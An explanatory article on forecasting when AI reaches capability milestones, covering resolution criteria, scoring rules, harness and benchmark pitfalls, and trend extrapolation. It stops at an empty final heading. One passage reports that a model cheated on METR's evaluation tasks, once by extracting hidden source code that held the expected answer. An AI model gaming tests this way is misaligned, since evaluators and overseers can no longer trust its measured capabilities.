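# Forecasting when AI will reach a capability, and how crowds compare with experts

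## What a forecast of an AI capability date consists of

A forecast of an AI capability date is a set of probabilities for when an AI system will first reach a *milestone*, a stated achievement such as answering 80% of the questions on a named test correctly. Most public forecasts come from betting markets, forecasting websites, and surveys of AI researchers or of people with a good forecasting record. Governments, companies and research funders use them to plan for systems that do not exist yet.

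A question about mathematics shows the parts. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Since October 2024 visitors to the forecasting website Metaculus have been able to say when an AI will solve one, under the heading *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability …* (2024). By 19 June 2026 seventeen people had done so. The median of their combined forecast was December 2035, which means they thought the milestone as likely to arrive before that month as after it. The whole forecast looked like this:

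| Period | Probability that the milestone arrives in it | Cumulative probability by its end |
|---|---|---|
| Before January 2030 | 26.5% | 26.5% |
| January 2030 to December 2035 | 23.5% | 50% |
| December 2035 to August 2045 | 25% | 75% |
| August 2045 to January 2070 | 17.7% | 92.7% |
| Later than January 2070, or never | 7.3% | |

The *cumulative probability* is the chance that the milestone has arrived by a given date. Metaculus publishes the median and upper quartile dates, and subtracting one from the other gives the time between them.

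Whether a capability has arrived depends on the *resolution criteria*, the written rules that decide if and when a forecast event has happened. Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, complains that confident people would rather claim that "AIs can never reason" than that an AI will never beat a human at Go, because events can refute the claim about Go. Events can also refute a forecast on the Millennium question, but its criteria are strict. The system has to work independently, so a proof that mathematicians find with a lot of help from an AI does not count. A peer-reviewed journal also has to publish the proof, which can take years, so the milestone could fall in 2031 even if an AI solved one of the problems in 2029.

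Small differences in the criteria make it easy to misread two forecasts as agreeing. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert on its panel gave a 60% chance that AI will solve a Millennium problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040. The Metaculus figure for 2040 is between 50% and 75%, so the two forecasts look similar. But the experts' question was easier because it also counted substantial assistance, so either the seventeen Metaculus forecasters were more optimistic about AI's progress in mathematics or they had seen another half-year of it.

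Without the last row of the table, forecasters would have to spread 100% over the years up to 2070, and the earlier figures would be too high. Metaculus puts "later" and "never" in the same row. For example, it asked when SpaceX's Super Heavy booster would fly, with a range ending on 29 March 2022. The booster had not flown by then, so Metaculus resolved the question as later than that date, without waiting to see whether it ever flew. Forecasters quote a median instead of an average because they can't average a date such as December 2035 with "never".

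The first row has its own flaw, which is that it puts more than a quarter of the probability into a single range that doesn't distinguish 2027 from 2029. Anyone setting a budget for 2028 needs that distinction.

### Why one date says little

Metaculus also has a much busier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. "Weakly general" is a lower bar that Metaculus defines by its own criteria. The median forecast was 21 October 2027 when 1,523 people had forecast, probably in late 2024. By 26 October 2026, about 1,800 people had forecast and the median was 3 September 2027.

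The median date moved by only seven weeks between the two forecasts, but the spread narrowed by about half. The middle half of the probability ran from December 2025 to March 2032 in the older forecast, more than six years, and from September 2026 to November 2029 in the newer one, about three years. Someone with a project due to finish in March 2032 would have read the older forecast as a one-in-four chance of finishing before the milestone arrived. Under the newer forecast, the project would have to finish in November 2029 to have the same chance.

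The lower quartile in the newer figures, 23 September 2026, was a month in the past, so the crowd had put a quarter of its probability on dates that had already passed. Some of the forecasts may have been out of date, because a forecast on Metaculus stands until its owner changes it. Some forecasters may also have suspected that a system had already met the criteria but that nobody had ruled on it yet.

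The mode, or single most likely year, can also mislead. A date forecast usually stretches far into the future but can't extend into the past, so its mode comes earlier than its median. When the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, released a newer model, the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the group's old mode with a new median-based date. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group calls that comparison wrong but admits it hadn't shown its old medians or its new mode very prominently. At least some of the delay that readers saw came from the change of statistic.

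A wide spread can also mean that everyone in a group is unsure, or that the group contains confident people who disagree. On the expert panel, Murphy and colleagues found that uncertainty and disagreement contributed about equally to the variation in forecasts. On the panel's Millennium question, a planner given only the figure "60%" would miss the disagreement among the experts. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, note that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter at only 30%.

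Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to use forecasts to structure scenarios, not as point estimates. That seems right for dates but less so for probabilities, which a planner still needs to decide how much to spend on each scenario.

### Who makes the forecasts

In a *prediction market*, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays a dollar and sells for 27 cents, the price can be read as a probability of about 27%. Kalshi and Polymarket use real money, while Manifold uses play money.

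A *forecasting platform* collects probabilities from its users and combines them, with no trading. Metaculus, the usual example for AI, is not a prediction market, although people often call it one (the RAND review does so in passing). Its users buy no shares and stake no money, as Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains. They compete for places on accuracy leaderboards, medals and tournament prizes. *Crowd* means the combined forecast of the self-selected people on a platform or in a market.

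*Domain experts* are people a survey team picks for their knowledge of the subject, here usually AI, regardless of their forecasting record. They see technical progress first-hand. Sarma and colleagues point out that none of them can have a track record on the arrival of AGI, because it has not arrived.

*Superforecasters*, by contrast, are people with an accurate record in earlier forecasting tournaments, whatever they know about AI. The term is a registered trademark of the company Good Judgment. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, initially used it for the strong forecasters whom Metaculus pays to set a baseline, but dropped it after learning of the trademark.

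Some studies ask more than one group the same questions, so that differences in wording cannot explain a gap between the answers. In a small pilot, METR (2025), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters about how far AI might speed up its own development. The expert panel is larger, and for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* it included AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

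### How to score a forecast

The simplest common measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who says 70% about an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the event does not happen, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. The score for a set of questions is the average, and lower is better. A forecaster who scores above 0.25 would have done better by saying 50% every time, which always scores exactly 0.25.

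Squaring may look like a fussy choice, but it keeps forecasters honest. Suppose the rule were simply that a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to whatever happened, with higher scores better. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* tries this on the roll of a die. The true chance of a six is about 17%, and a forecaster who says so averages 0.72. A forecaster who says 5% averages 0.80. The lie pays, and saying 0% pays better still. (The absolute loss, which the teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) list alongside the Brier score, is the same rule turned upside down.)

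A *proper* scoring rule is one under which forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. The algebra for the Brier score is short. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance and states some probability *q*. The expected score is

0.7 × (1 − *q*)² + 0.3 × *q*² = 0.21 + (*q* − 0.7)².

The forecaster can't reduce the 0.21, because it comes from the uncertainty of the event. The other term is zero when *q* is 0.7 and grows as *q* moves away from 0.7 in either direction. Exaggerating the forecast to 90% raises the expected score to 0.25, which is no better than answering 50%, and exaggerating it to 100% raises the score to 0.30.

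The *logarithmic score* is also proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise, and higher is better. It differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats overconfidence. Moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the score by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it does not. Someone who says 0% about an event that then happens scores minus infinity, which later successes cannot offset. The worst possible Brier score is 1. Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm and keeps yes-or-no forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the scores on those questions stay finite.

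If the event happens within the question's range, the same score uses the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the date it happened. If the event happens before the range or has not happened by its end, the score uses the total probability the forecaster gave that outcome. Before any rescaling, the forecast in the table scores ln(0.265), about −1.3, if the Millennium milestone comes before 2030, and ln(0.073), about −2.6, if 2070 passes without it.

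*Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Of the events a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely, about 70% happen. Calibration is a property of many forecasts together, so a single miss at 70% doesn't show that a forecaster is poorly calibrated. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being useful. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet, and averages a Brier score of 0.21. One who correctly sorts the days into 90% and 10% chances of rain averages a better 0.09.

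### Why AI dates are hard to score

Judging forecasts requires outcomes, and few long-range AI questions have resolved. The Millennium question may not resolve until 2070. When Metaculus reviewed its own AI questions some years ago, it found only 64 resolved questions with a yes-or-no answer and 88 with a number or date. With so few questions, luck has a large effect on scores. The reviewers simulated a perfectly calibrated crowd on the 64 yes-or-no questions, and it did worse than the real crowd nearly a quarter of the time. Lu cites a similar calculation for a 50-question tournament, in which a forecaster with perfect probabilities loses 24% of the time to one whose probabilities are quite noisy.

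A long list of AI questions may hold less evidence than its length suggests, because the questions tend to resolve together. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, which gathers forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold, had fourteen entries in November 2026 on whether AGI would arrive before a given year, with probabilities from 27% for 2028 to 84% for 2046. If AGI arrives in 2029, the first entry turns out false and the other thirteen true, and a forecaster who guessed that date gets credit repeatedly for one correct guess. Questions about different milestones can have the same problem to a lesser degree, since one strong new model may pass several tests in the same month. Metaculus typically gives strongly correlated questions less weight in its tournaments, which helps, but someone has to judge how correlated they are.

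Accurate forecasts can look too late at first, because the milestones that arrive early are the first to get dates. If a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 unrelated milestones a 25% chance of arriving before 2028 and a median of 2030, about 25 will have arrived by the start of 2028, all ahead of their medians. Anyone who checks only those 25, ignoring the 75 that have not yet arrived, will conclude that the forecaster expects AI progress to be much slower than it is.

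The same lopsidedness would let forecasters game a score that counted only the days until a question resolved. A question such as whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030 can resolve Yes on any day but can resolve No only at the end. Forecasters could therefore improve their expected score by predicting nearly 100% at first and lowering the forecast later. Metaculus prevents this by entering a score of zero for every day between an early resolution and the planned closing date, so people who were right early sometimes score lower than they expected.

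The fix for the 100 milestones is to choose the checking date in advance and score every forecast on that date, including those for milestones that have not arrived. At the start of 2028, 25 milestones have arrived and 75 have not, so the forecaster's 25% is exactly right. Repeating the check at several fixed dates tests the whole spread of probabilities across dates. The ranked probability score, which is related to the Brier score and designed for ordered periods, works roughly this way.

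## Writing a question that can be resolved

Nobody could score a forecast for the question "When will AI learn new games as well as people do?" because it has no resolution criteria. Someone has to choose a test, a target score, which systems count, what help and how much money they may use, who measures the result, a deadline, and what happens if the test changes or disappears. Any of these choices can change the date, and some determine whether the milestone has already been reached.

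### The test and the score

The name of a test is often not specific enough. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests run by the ARC Prize foundation. The first two versions consist of static puzzles, while ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules and goal the player has to work out without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3. The model would therefore meet a forecast of "85% on ARC-AGI" on the first two versions but not on the third.

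A system's score also depends on which tasks are used. ARC Prize publishes 25 of the ARC-AGI-3 games and keeps the rest private, which makes it harder for developers to tune a system to them. OpenAI reports in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the benchmark but 13.3% on the public games.

A percentage on ARC-AGI-3 also depends on how efficiently a system plays, so it isn't the share of games finished. ARC Prize compares the number of actions used on each level with a human baseline, and 100% means clearing every level at least as efficiently as the median person who completed it. People often fall short of that. One trader on Manifold finished a game's eight levels in 469 actions, against a baseline total of 577, but scored 76.6% because of a couple of slow levels. OpenAI estimates that the average human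 tester scored 48% on the public games. "As well as people do" could therefore mean 48% or 100%, and whoever writes the question has to specify which.

How cheating is counted can matter more than any of this. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

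A question about when a model will reach a time horizon of 50 hours would therefore have resolved in June 2026 under two of these rules, but not under METR's standard rule, which treats cheating as failure. It is sensible to write the standard rule into the question, since forecasters can read it in advance. But the 95% confidence interval for the standard estimate of 11.3 hours runs from 5 to 40 hours, and METR doesn't consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. The criteria should therefore specify whether a figure counts if its publisher doesn't consider it robust.

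### The systems, the help and the money

A language model needs other software around it to play a game or repair a program. This software, the *harness*, passes the model information, carries out its actions and controls how much of its earlier work it can see. In September 2026 ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed, which preserve the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* includes these scores on the semi-private games, shown here with running costs to the nearest thousand dollars:

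| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,000) | 98.4% ($19,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

A question with a 90% threshold would have resolved that day under the Provider Adapter harness, even with reasoning effort set to none, but stayed open under the Standard harness. With a 50% threshold, the choice of harness would not have mattered as long as the question counted the model's best setting.

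Memory settings can make a large difference to a model's score, as OpenAI had found two months earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

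ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it allows a like-for-like comparison between companies, and because ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI recommends the settings it uses in its own products. Those settings are better for forecasting what people will be able to do with AI, because users get those features. A forecast that extends a series of past scores needs the harness that produced them. News reports, including one from TNW, ignored the difference in harnesses when they compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* later explained. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which produced the 7.8%.

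The criteria should say whether the question is about a "model" or a "system", which is a broader term. The chip company NVIDIA put Claude Opus 5 inside an agent system with a persistent memory and a supervisor that steps in when the agent gets stuck. This system scored 100% on the public games, while ARC Prize's figure for the model was about 30%. NVIDIA warns against treating the difference as a measure of what its software added, because the two runs also differed in other ways. Still, its result would have resolved a question about "any AI system" on the public games as Yes, but not one about a model in the Standard harness. The criteria should also say whether versions that aren't for sale count. TNW reports that OpenAI published a score for GPT-5.6 Sol at a reasoning level that it doesn't offer commercially.

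Spending limits have already caused similar-looking questions to resolve differently. Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%*, about the original ARC test, resolved to 20 December 2024. Manifold's *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set* had a cost limit of roughly $10,000, and its option for 1 January 2025 resolved No. One trader pointed out that OpenAI's o3 had passed 85% but had cost far more than the limit allowed. Traders later put an 18% chance on no system reaching 85% within the limit before 2026. Metaculus' *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* (2024), whose title is almost the same as that of the resolved Metaculus question, was still open in November 2025 with an estimate of June 2026.

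A question can also inherit a cost limit from the source used to resolve it. Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* relies on ARC Prize's public leaderboard. According to a note on the *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. Every Astra run in the table above cost more than that. ARC Prize has said it will list results from both harnesses there, so the note is probably out of date, but a trader who had bet against 50% could reasonably cite it.

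### Who measures, and which date counts

Manifold's 50% market accepts only scores that ARC Prize has verified. In a related Manifold market, a trader pointed to a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 80% on the public games with a fairly simple harness. That run didn't count because nobody had verified it. Requiring verification delays the milestone, but it excludes scores that nobody else can reproduce.

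Company announcements are a less reliable basis for resolving a question. TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found that five of the published metrics had changed. The score listed for a competitor, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, on the mathematics test FrontierMath went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. If a question had depended on whether the post gave Fable 5.1 a score of at least 80%, the answer would have changed from yes to no and back to yes. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have a few percentage points of noise.

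Independent measurers make choices of their own. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems, but the research organisation Epoch AI runs only the 484 that work on its computers. The organisation also upgraded its harness significantly in February 2026, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, so a rise in its scores around then may not all be due to better models. Measurers also depend on developers for access to models. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval to publish the results. The review did not change METR's conclusions, but METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

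The deadline needs a rule about which event has to happen before it, because an announcement and its confirmation or publication can fall in different years, as with the Millennium question. Manifold's market on 85% used the date when someone first reported the method, with a cut-off at midnight Pacific time. For a question on the 2025 ARC competition, the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open stated that a disqualified model's score would not count and that the closing date would move if the organisers postponed their deadline.

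Testers may also run out of time. ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 at only one level of reasoning effort because the testing window was short. So the first published score can be lower than the model's best, and a question that closes soon after a launch may miss a higher score published later.

### When the test changes or disappears

In February 2026 OpenAI said SWE-bench Verified was no longer suitable for measuring the best models. It had audited 27.6% of the problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of those had faulty tests that reject working solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months, and someone might well have been forecasting when it would reach 90%. But a model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would have scored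 about 84%. To reach 90%, it would also have had to pass more than 30 of the faulty problems, perhaps by happening to write the one solution that each test accepts.

A clause that moves the question to whatever replacement the experts recommend would have failed as a safeguard here. OpenAI encouraged people to switch to another test, SWE-bench Pro, but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

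Correcting a benchmark causes a milder form of the same problem. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By the time the corrected version came out on 12 June, the share of problems with errors had risen to 42%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary on a site that collects AI news, reports that the corrections raised scores and left the ranking of models broadly the same. The higher scores brought models closer to any percentage a forecaster was waiting for them to reach, although no model had improved.

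ARC Prize changed the scoring of ARC-AGI-3 on 14 April, within weeks of people starting to bet on it (*ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, 2026). The baseline on each level is now the median human player instead of the second-best, whose one lucky early choice could set a standard that others had little chance of matching. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* puts the overall effect at about half a percentage point. The creator of Manifold's 50% market was annoyed, because people had traded on the old meaning of the score, and would have preferred to keep the original rules. But ARC Prize doesn't publish the results needed to recalculate the scores, so the market switched to the new rules.

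Half a point hardly matters when the threshold is 50%, but the episode shows that "use the original version" works only if someone can still compute the original score. A question writer can avoid this problem by naming a person to decide and the principle they should follow. Cancelling the question is fair to the forecasters but leaves a planner without a forecast. Treating a withdrawn test as "milestone not reached" is worse, because the forecast becomes partly a guess about how long the test will stay in use, which adds probability to the "later or never" row for a reason unrelated to AI.

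### Broad milestones and the effect of wording

No single test covers a milestone such as "AI can do everyone's job", so surveys usually describe it in words. The research group AI Impacts described it in two ways in its 2023 survey of AI researchers. "High-level machine intelligence" meant that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while "full automation of labor" meant that machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of reaching the first by 2047 and the second by 2116.

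An occupation seems to be just a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, and the gap surprised the people who ran the survey. One explanation is that researchers think a job involves more than its tasks. Another is that the word "occupation" made them think about how long it would take to replace doctors and teachers, although the question was only about what would be feasible. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right. A planner who had seen only one of the dates wouldn't know how much it depended on whether the question asked about tasks or occupations.

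Wording matters for narrow milestones as well. In the group's 2016 survey, researchers who were asked when there would be a 50% chance of AI writing a top-forty hit gave a median answer of ten years. When the question instead asked for the probability of this happening within ten years, the median answer was 27.5%. An analyst later compared the two forms across ten forecasts from that survey. Asking for a probability implied a later date in five cases, an earlier date in two, and made no difference in three. The sample is small, but it supports asking in both forms when a lot depends on the answer.

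### Leaving the decision to a later panel

Another way to handle a broad milestone is to let people judge it when the time comes. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with its expert panel, describing scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. The institute then asked the experts what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. On average, they answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. When the institute published the results in November 2025, it presented these figures as the probabilities the experts gave each scenario.

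Critics objected that panelists had to choose one of the three scenarios and that even the slow one was ambitious. The slow scenario included AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Someone who expected less progress than this would still have had to predict votes for "slow". The figures could therefore show at most which scenario would fit best, not whether it would come true.

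Their other, more fundamental objection was that a share of votes is not a probability. Someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose "slow" should answer 30%, whether they are 51% or 99% sure. Similarly, a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote might give them a 90% chance of winning.

The two numbers are the same if the whole panel is certain to agree in 2030. A forecaster who gives rapid progress a 23% chance should then expect it to get 23% of the votes on average. (A forecaster who gave the most likely share instead of the average would answer 0%.) If the panel may be divided, the two numbers can differ. Someone certain that 23% will vote for rapid progress, 49% for moderate and 28% for slow would also answer 23%, while being sure that rapid progress will lose. The panel is quite likely to be divided, since one of the report's authors said in reply to the critics that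 some people thought the slow scenario had already been achieved.

That author defended the method, arguing that later votes make it possible to reward accurate answers to questions that are otherwise hard to settle, but agreed that the results needed the words "best matching". By early December the institute had gone further and rewritten the claim, which now reads that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The new wording is correct but less useful to planners, who want a probability. The institute could have got one by asking how likely it was that more than half the panel would choose "rapid".

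### Arguments over whether a milestone has arrived

Even specific milestones lead to disputes if nobody has named a judge. In early 2023, an analyst went through the narrow tasks listed in the 2016 survey to decide which ones AI could already do, and other people disagreed with several of the rulings.

One milestone was to beat the best human players of the video game StarCraft II at least half the time. DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten 99.8% of human players but not the champions. The analyst first counted the milestone as met and then changed the ruling. Another reader thought either ruling could be justified, because DeepMind had limited how fast AlphaStar could act, and an unrestricted version might well have beaten anyone. Another milestone was to write sorting code when "given only" a description of a sorted list and some examples. Language models could write such code, but their training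 data contained plenty of it. The analyst decided that "given" referred to what the model received after training, but a critic strongly disagreed.

Angry Birds raised a different problem. The experts had given a 90% chance that AI would be able to beat people at the game by then, but no AI had done so, most likely because no major laboratory had seriously tried. The survey had told respondents to ignore whether anyone would choose to do the task, whereas the analyst counted only public achievements. This made the experts look too optimistic about a task that may have been easy.

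The cut-off date also affected the results. Microsoft's Bing chatbot came out just too late to count towards the milestone of writing a high-school essay that would get high marks. Counting it would have raised the number of milestones met from 10 to 11 and worsened the experts' Brier score from 0.21 to 0.24.

### A checklist for question writers

- Which version of the test counts, and which set of tasks within it?
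- What score is needed, how is it calculated, and what happens to results obtained by cheating?
- Does the question concern a model or any system built around one, and must the public be able to use it?
- Which harness is allowed, and how much may a run cost?
- Whose measurement counts, and is an unverified or disputed figure enough?
- Does the date refer to the announcement, the measurement or its publication?
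- Who decides, and on what principle, if the test is corrected or withdrawn, or if nobody runs it?
- Would two people who disagree about AI resolve an invented borderline case the same way?

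## Turning a benchmark trend into a date

Once a question names a test and a target score, a forecaster can make a first estimate of when AI will reach that score by extending the trend in past scores. The forecaster lists models by release date, keeps the ones that set a record, plots the records on a scale where they rise in roughly a straight line, extends the line to the target, and widens the resulting date into a range to allow for error. Every score has to come from the same harness and the same version of the test, or a change of method will look like progress.

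### Choosing a scale for percentages

Suppose the best score on a test goes from 10% to 20% in six months. A straight line through those two scores reaches 80% after another 36 months. But real scores tend to follow an S-curve, rising slowly while most questions are out of reach, quickly through the middle, and slowly again when only the hardest questions are left. A straight line drawn from the bottom of the curve therefore gives a date that is too late.

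Odds handle this better. A score of 10% means odds of 1 to 9 and a score of 20% means 1 to 4, so the odds grew by a factor of 2.25 in six months. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1, which is 16 times the odds at 20%. *Log-odds*, ln(p/(1−p)), turn this repeated multiplication into equal steps, so an S-curve becomes a straight line. The three scores come out at −2.197, −1.386 and 1.386, and the remaining time is

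6 months × (1.386 + 1.386) / (2.197 − 1.386) ≈ 20.5 months.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews forecasts he made in 2025. He had expected the best score on the mathematics test FrontierMath to be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, though Epoch AI's corrections to the test in June may account for part of the rise. One reason he gives for the miss is that he hadn't fully appreciated that a jump from 2% to 4% is as big as one from 10% to 20%. Treating every doubling as equal progress works only for low scores, because going from 40% to 80% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by six rather than roughly two, but forecasts about hard tests usually start from low scores.

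The choice of scale matters less once scores reach the middle. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Extending those figures gives the following waits, counted from October:

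| Tasks | Target | Straight line | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 80% | 10 months | 10 months |
| 2–4 hours | 95% | 15 months | 21 months |
| 4–8 hours | 80% | 14 months | 11 months |
| 4–8 hours | 95% | 19 months | 19 months |

For the shorter tasks, the two methods agree on when agents will reach 80%, but the straight line reaches 95% six months sooner because it ignores the flattening at the top. The log-odds column implausibly has agents reaching 95% on the longer tasks before the shorter ones. Two scores per line aren't enough to support a date almost two years away. The tasks may also have changed. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have given agents different work as the models improved.

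### Measures that double

A time horizon has no upper limit, so it needs a different calculation. METR gives a model a set of software tasks, runs it six times on each, and fits a curve that predicts success from the time a human expert needs. The task length at which the curve crosses 80% is the model's 80% time horizon, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so the date at which they reach a target is

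today + log₂(target / current) × doubling time.

On 8 May 2026 METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Less than three weeks earlier the record had been 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Going from 3.1 hours to 8 takes log₂(8/3.1), or 1.37, doublings. If each doubling takes 4.2 months, the horizon will reach 8 hours in 5.7 months, at the end of October 2026. If each takes seven months, as METR originally reported, it will take 9.6 months, until late February 2027. The 4.2-month figure lies between the 4 and 4.5 months that two forecasters adopted in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Todd dates the three-hour mark to April, and starting there would make both dates up to a month earlier.

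The October date has passed, but the evidence doesn't clearly show whether the forecast was right. METR released new results on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and that some abilities are still improving exponentially, which is compatible with both dates.

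Outside estimates fall on either side of 8 hours. In late October Todd thought his forecast of 6 hours by the end of the year was on track, and at the faster rate the horizon would then reach 8 hours in February. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, says that a conversion from Epoch AI's index of general capability gives an 80% horizon 33 times as long as the 16 minutes he finds for real tasks at OpenAI, which works out at about 9 hours. Neither figure is a METR measurement, so it is too early to say whether the October forecast was right. A result from METR's new tasks would also need careful interpretation, because the previous change of tasks alone raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55%.

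### How much history to use

The forecaster also has to decide how far back the trend should go. In January METR (2026) gave doubling times for three starting years. The table applies each of them to the May figure, with a second target of 160 hours, or four working weeks:

| Models included | Doubling time | 8 hours | 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | February 2027 | May 2029 |
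| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | November 2026 | May 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | September 2026 | September 2027 |

These are doubling times for the 50% horizon, but METR finds that the 80% trend is very similar. Changing the starting year moves the nearer date by five months and the further one by 20 months.

A long history protects against mistaking a lucky run of models for a new trend, but it includes models built in ways that companies have since abandoned. The most recent window offers less protection because it contains few record-setting models. METR gives a 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 (107 to 161 days) but none for the doubling time since 2024.

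Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, ran into this problem with a forecast for the end of 2026, which she revisits in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The best 50% horizon at the time was about five hours. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised that to 24 in case the recent pace was faster. Then Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated 12 hours. From there, even doubling every seven months would give about 35 hours by the end of December, and doubling every four months would give nearly 80. Todd made a similar compromise, often forecasting halfway between the old trend and the new one. Progress stayed on the faster trend, which he says is a big reason his early forecasts were too slow.

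Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is a partial check. It combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale, so harder tests can still measure progress when easier ones no longer challenge the models. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. iXBT reports Epoch AI's estimate of the increase as 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

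Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At fourteen points a year, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months; at the pace before April 2024, it doubles roughly every eight months. Those rates are close to METR's for the recent and the full history. The rule comes from models that METR had measured, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate studies would be. Still, a forecaster who used only the full history would now need a reason to expect the old pace to return.

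### How far METR's figures can be trusted

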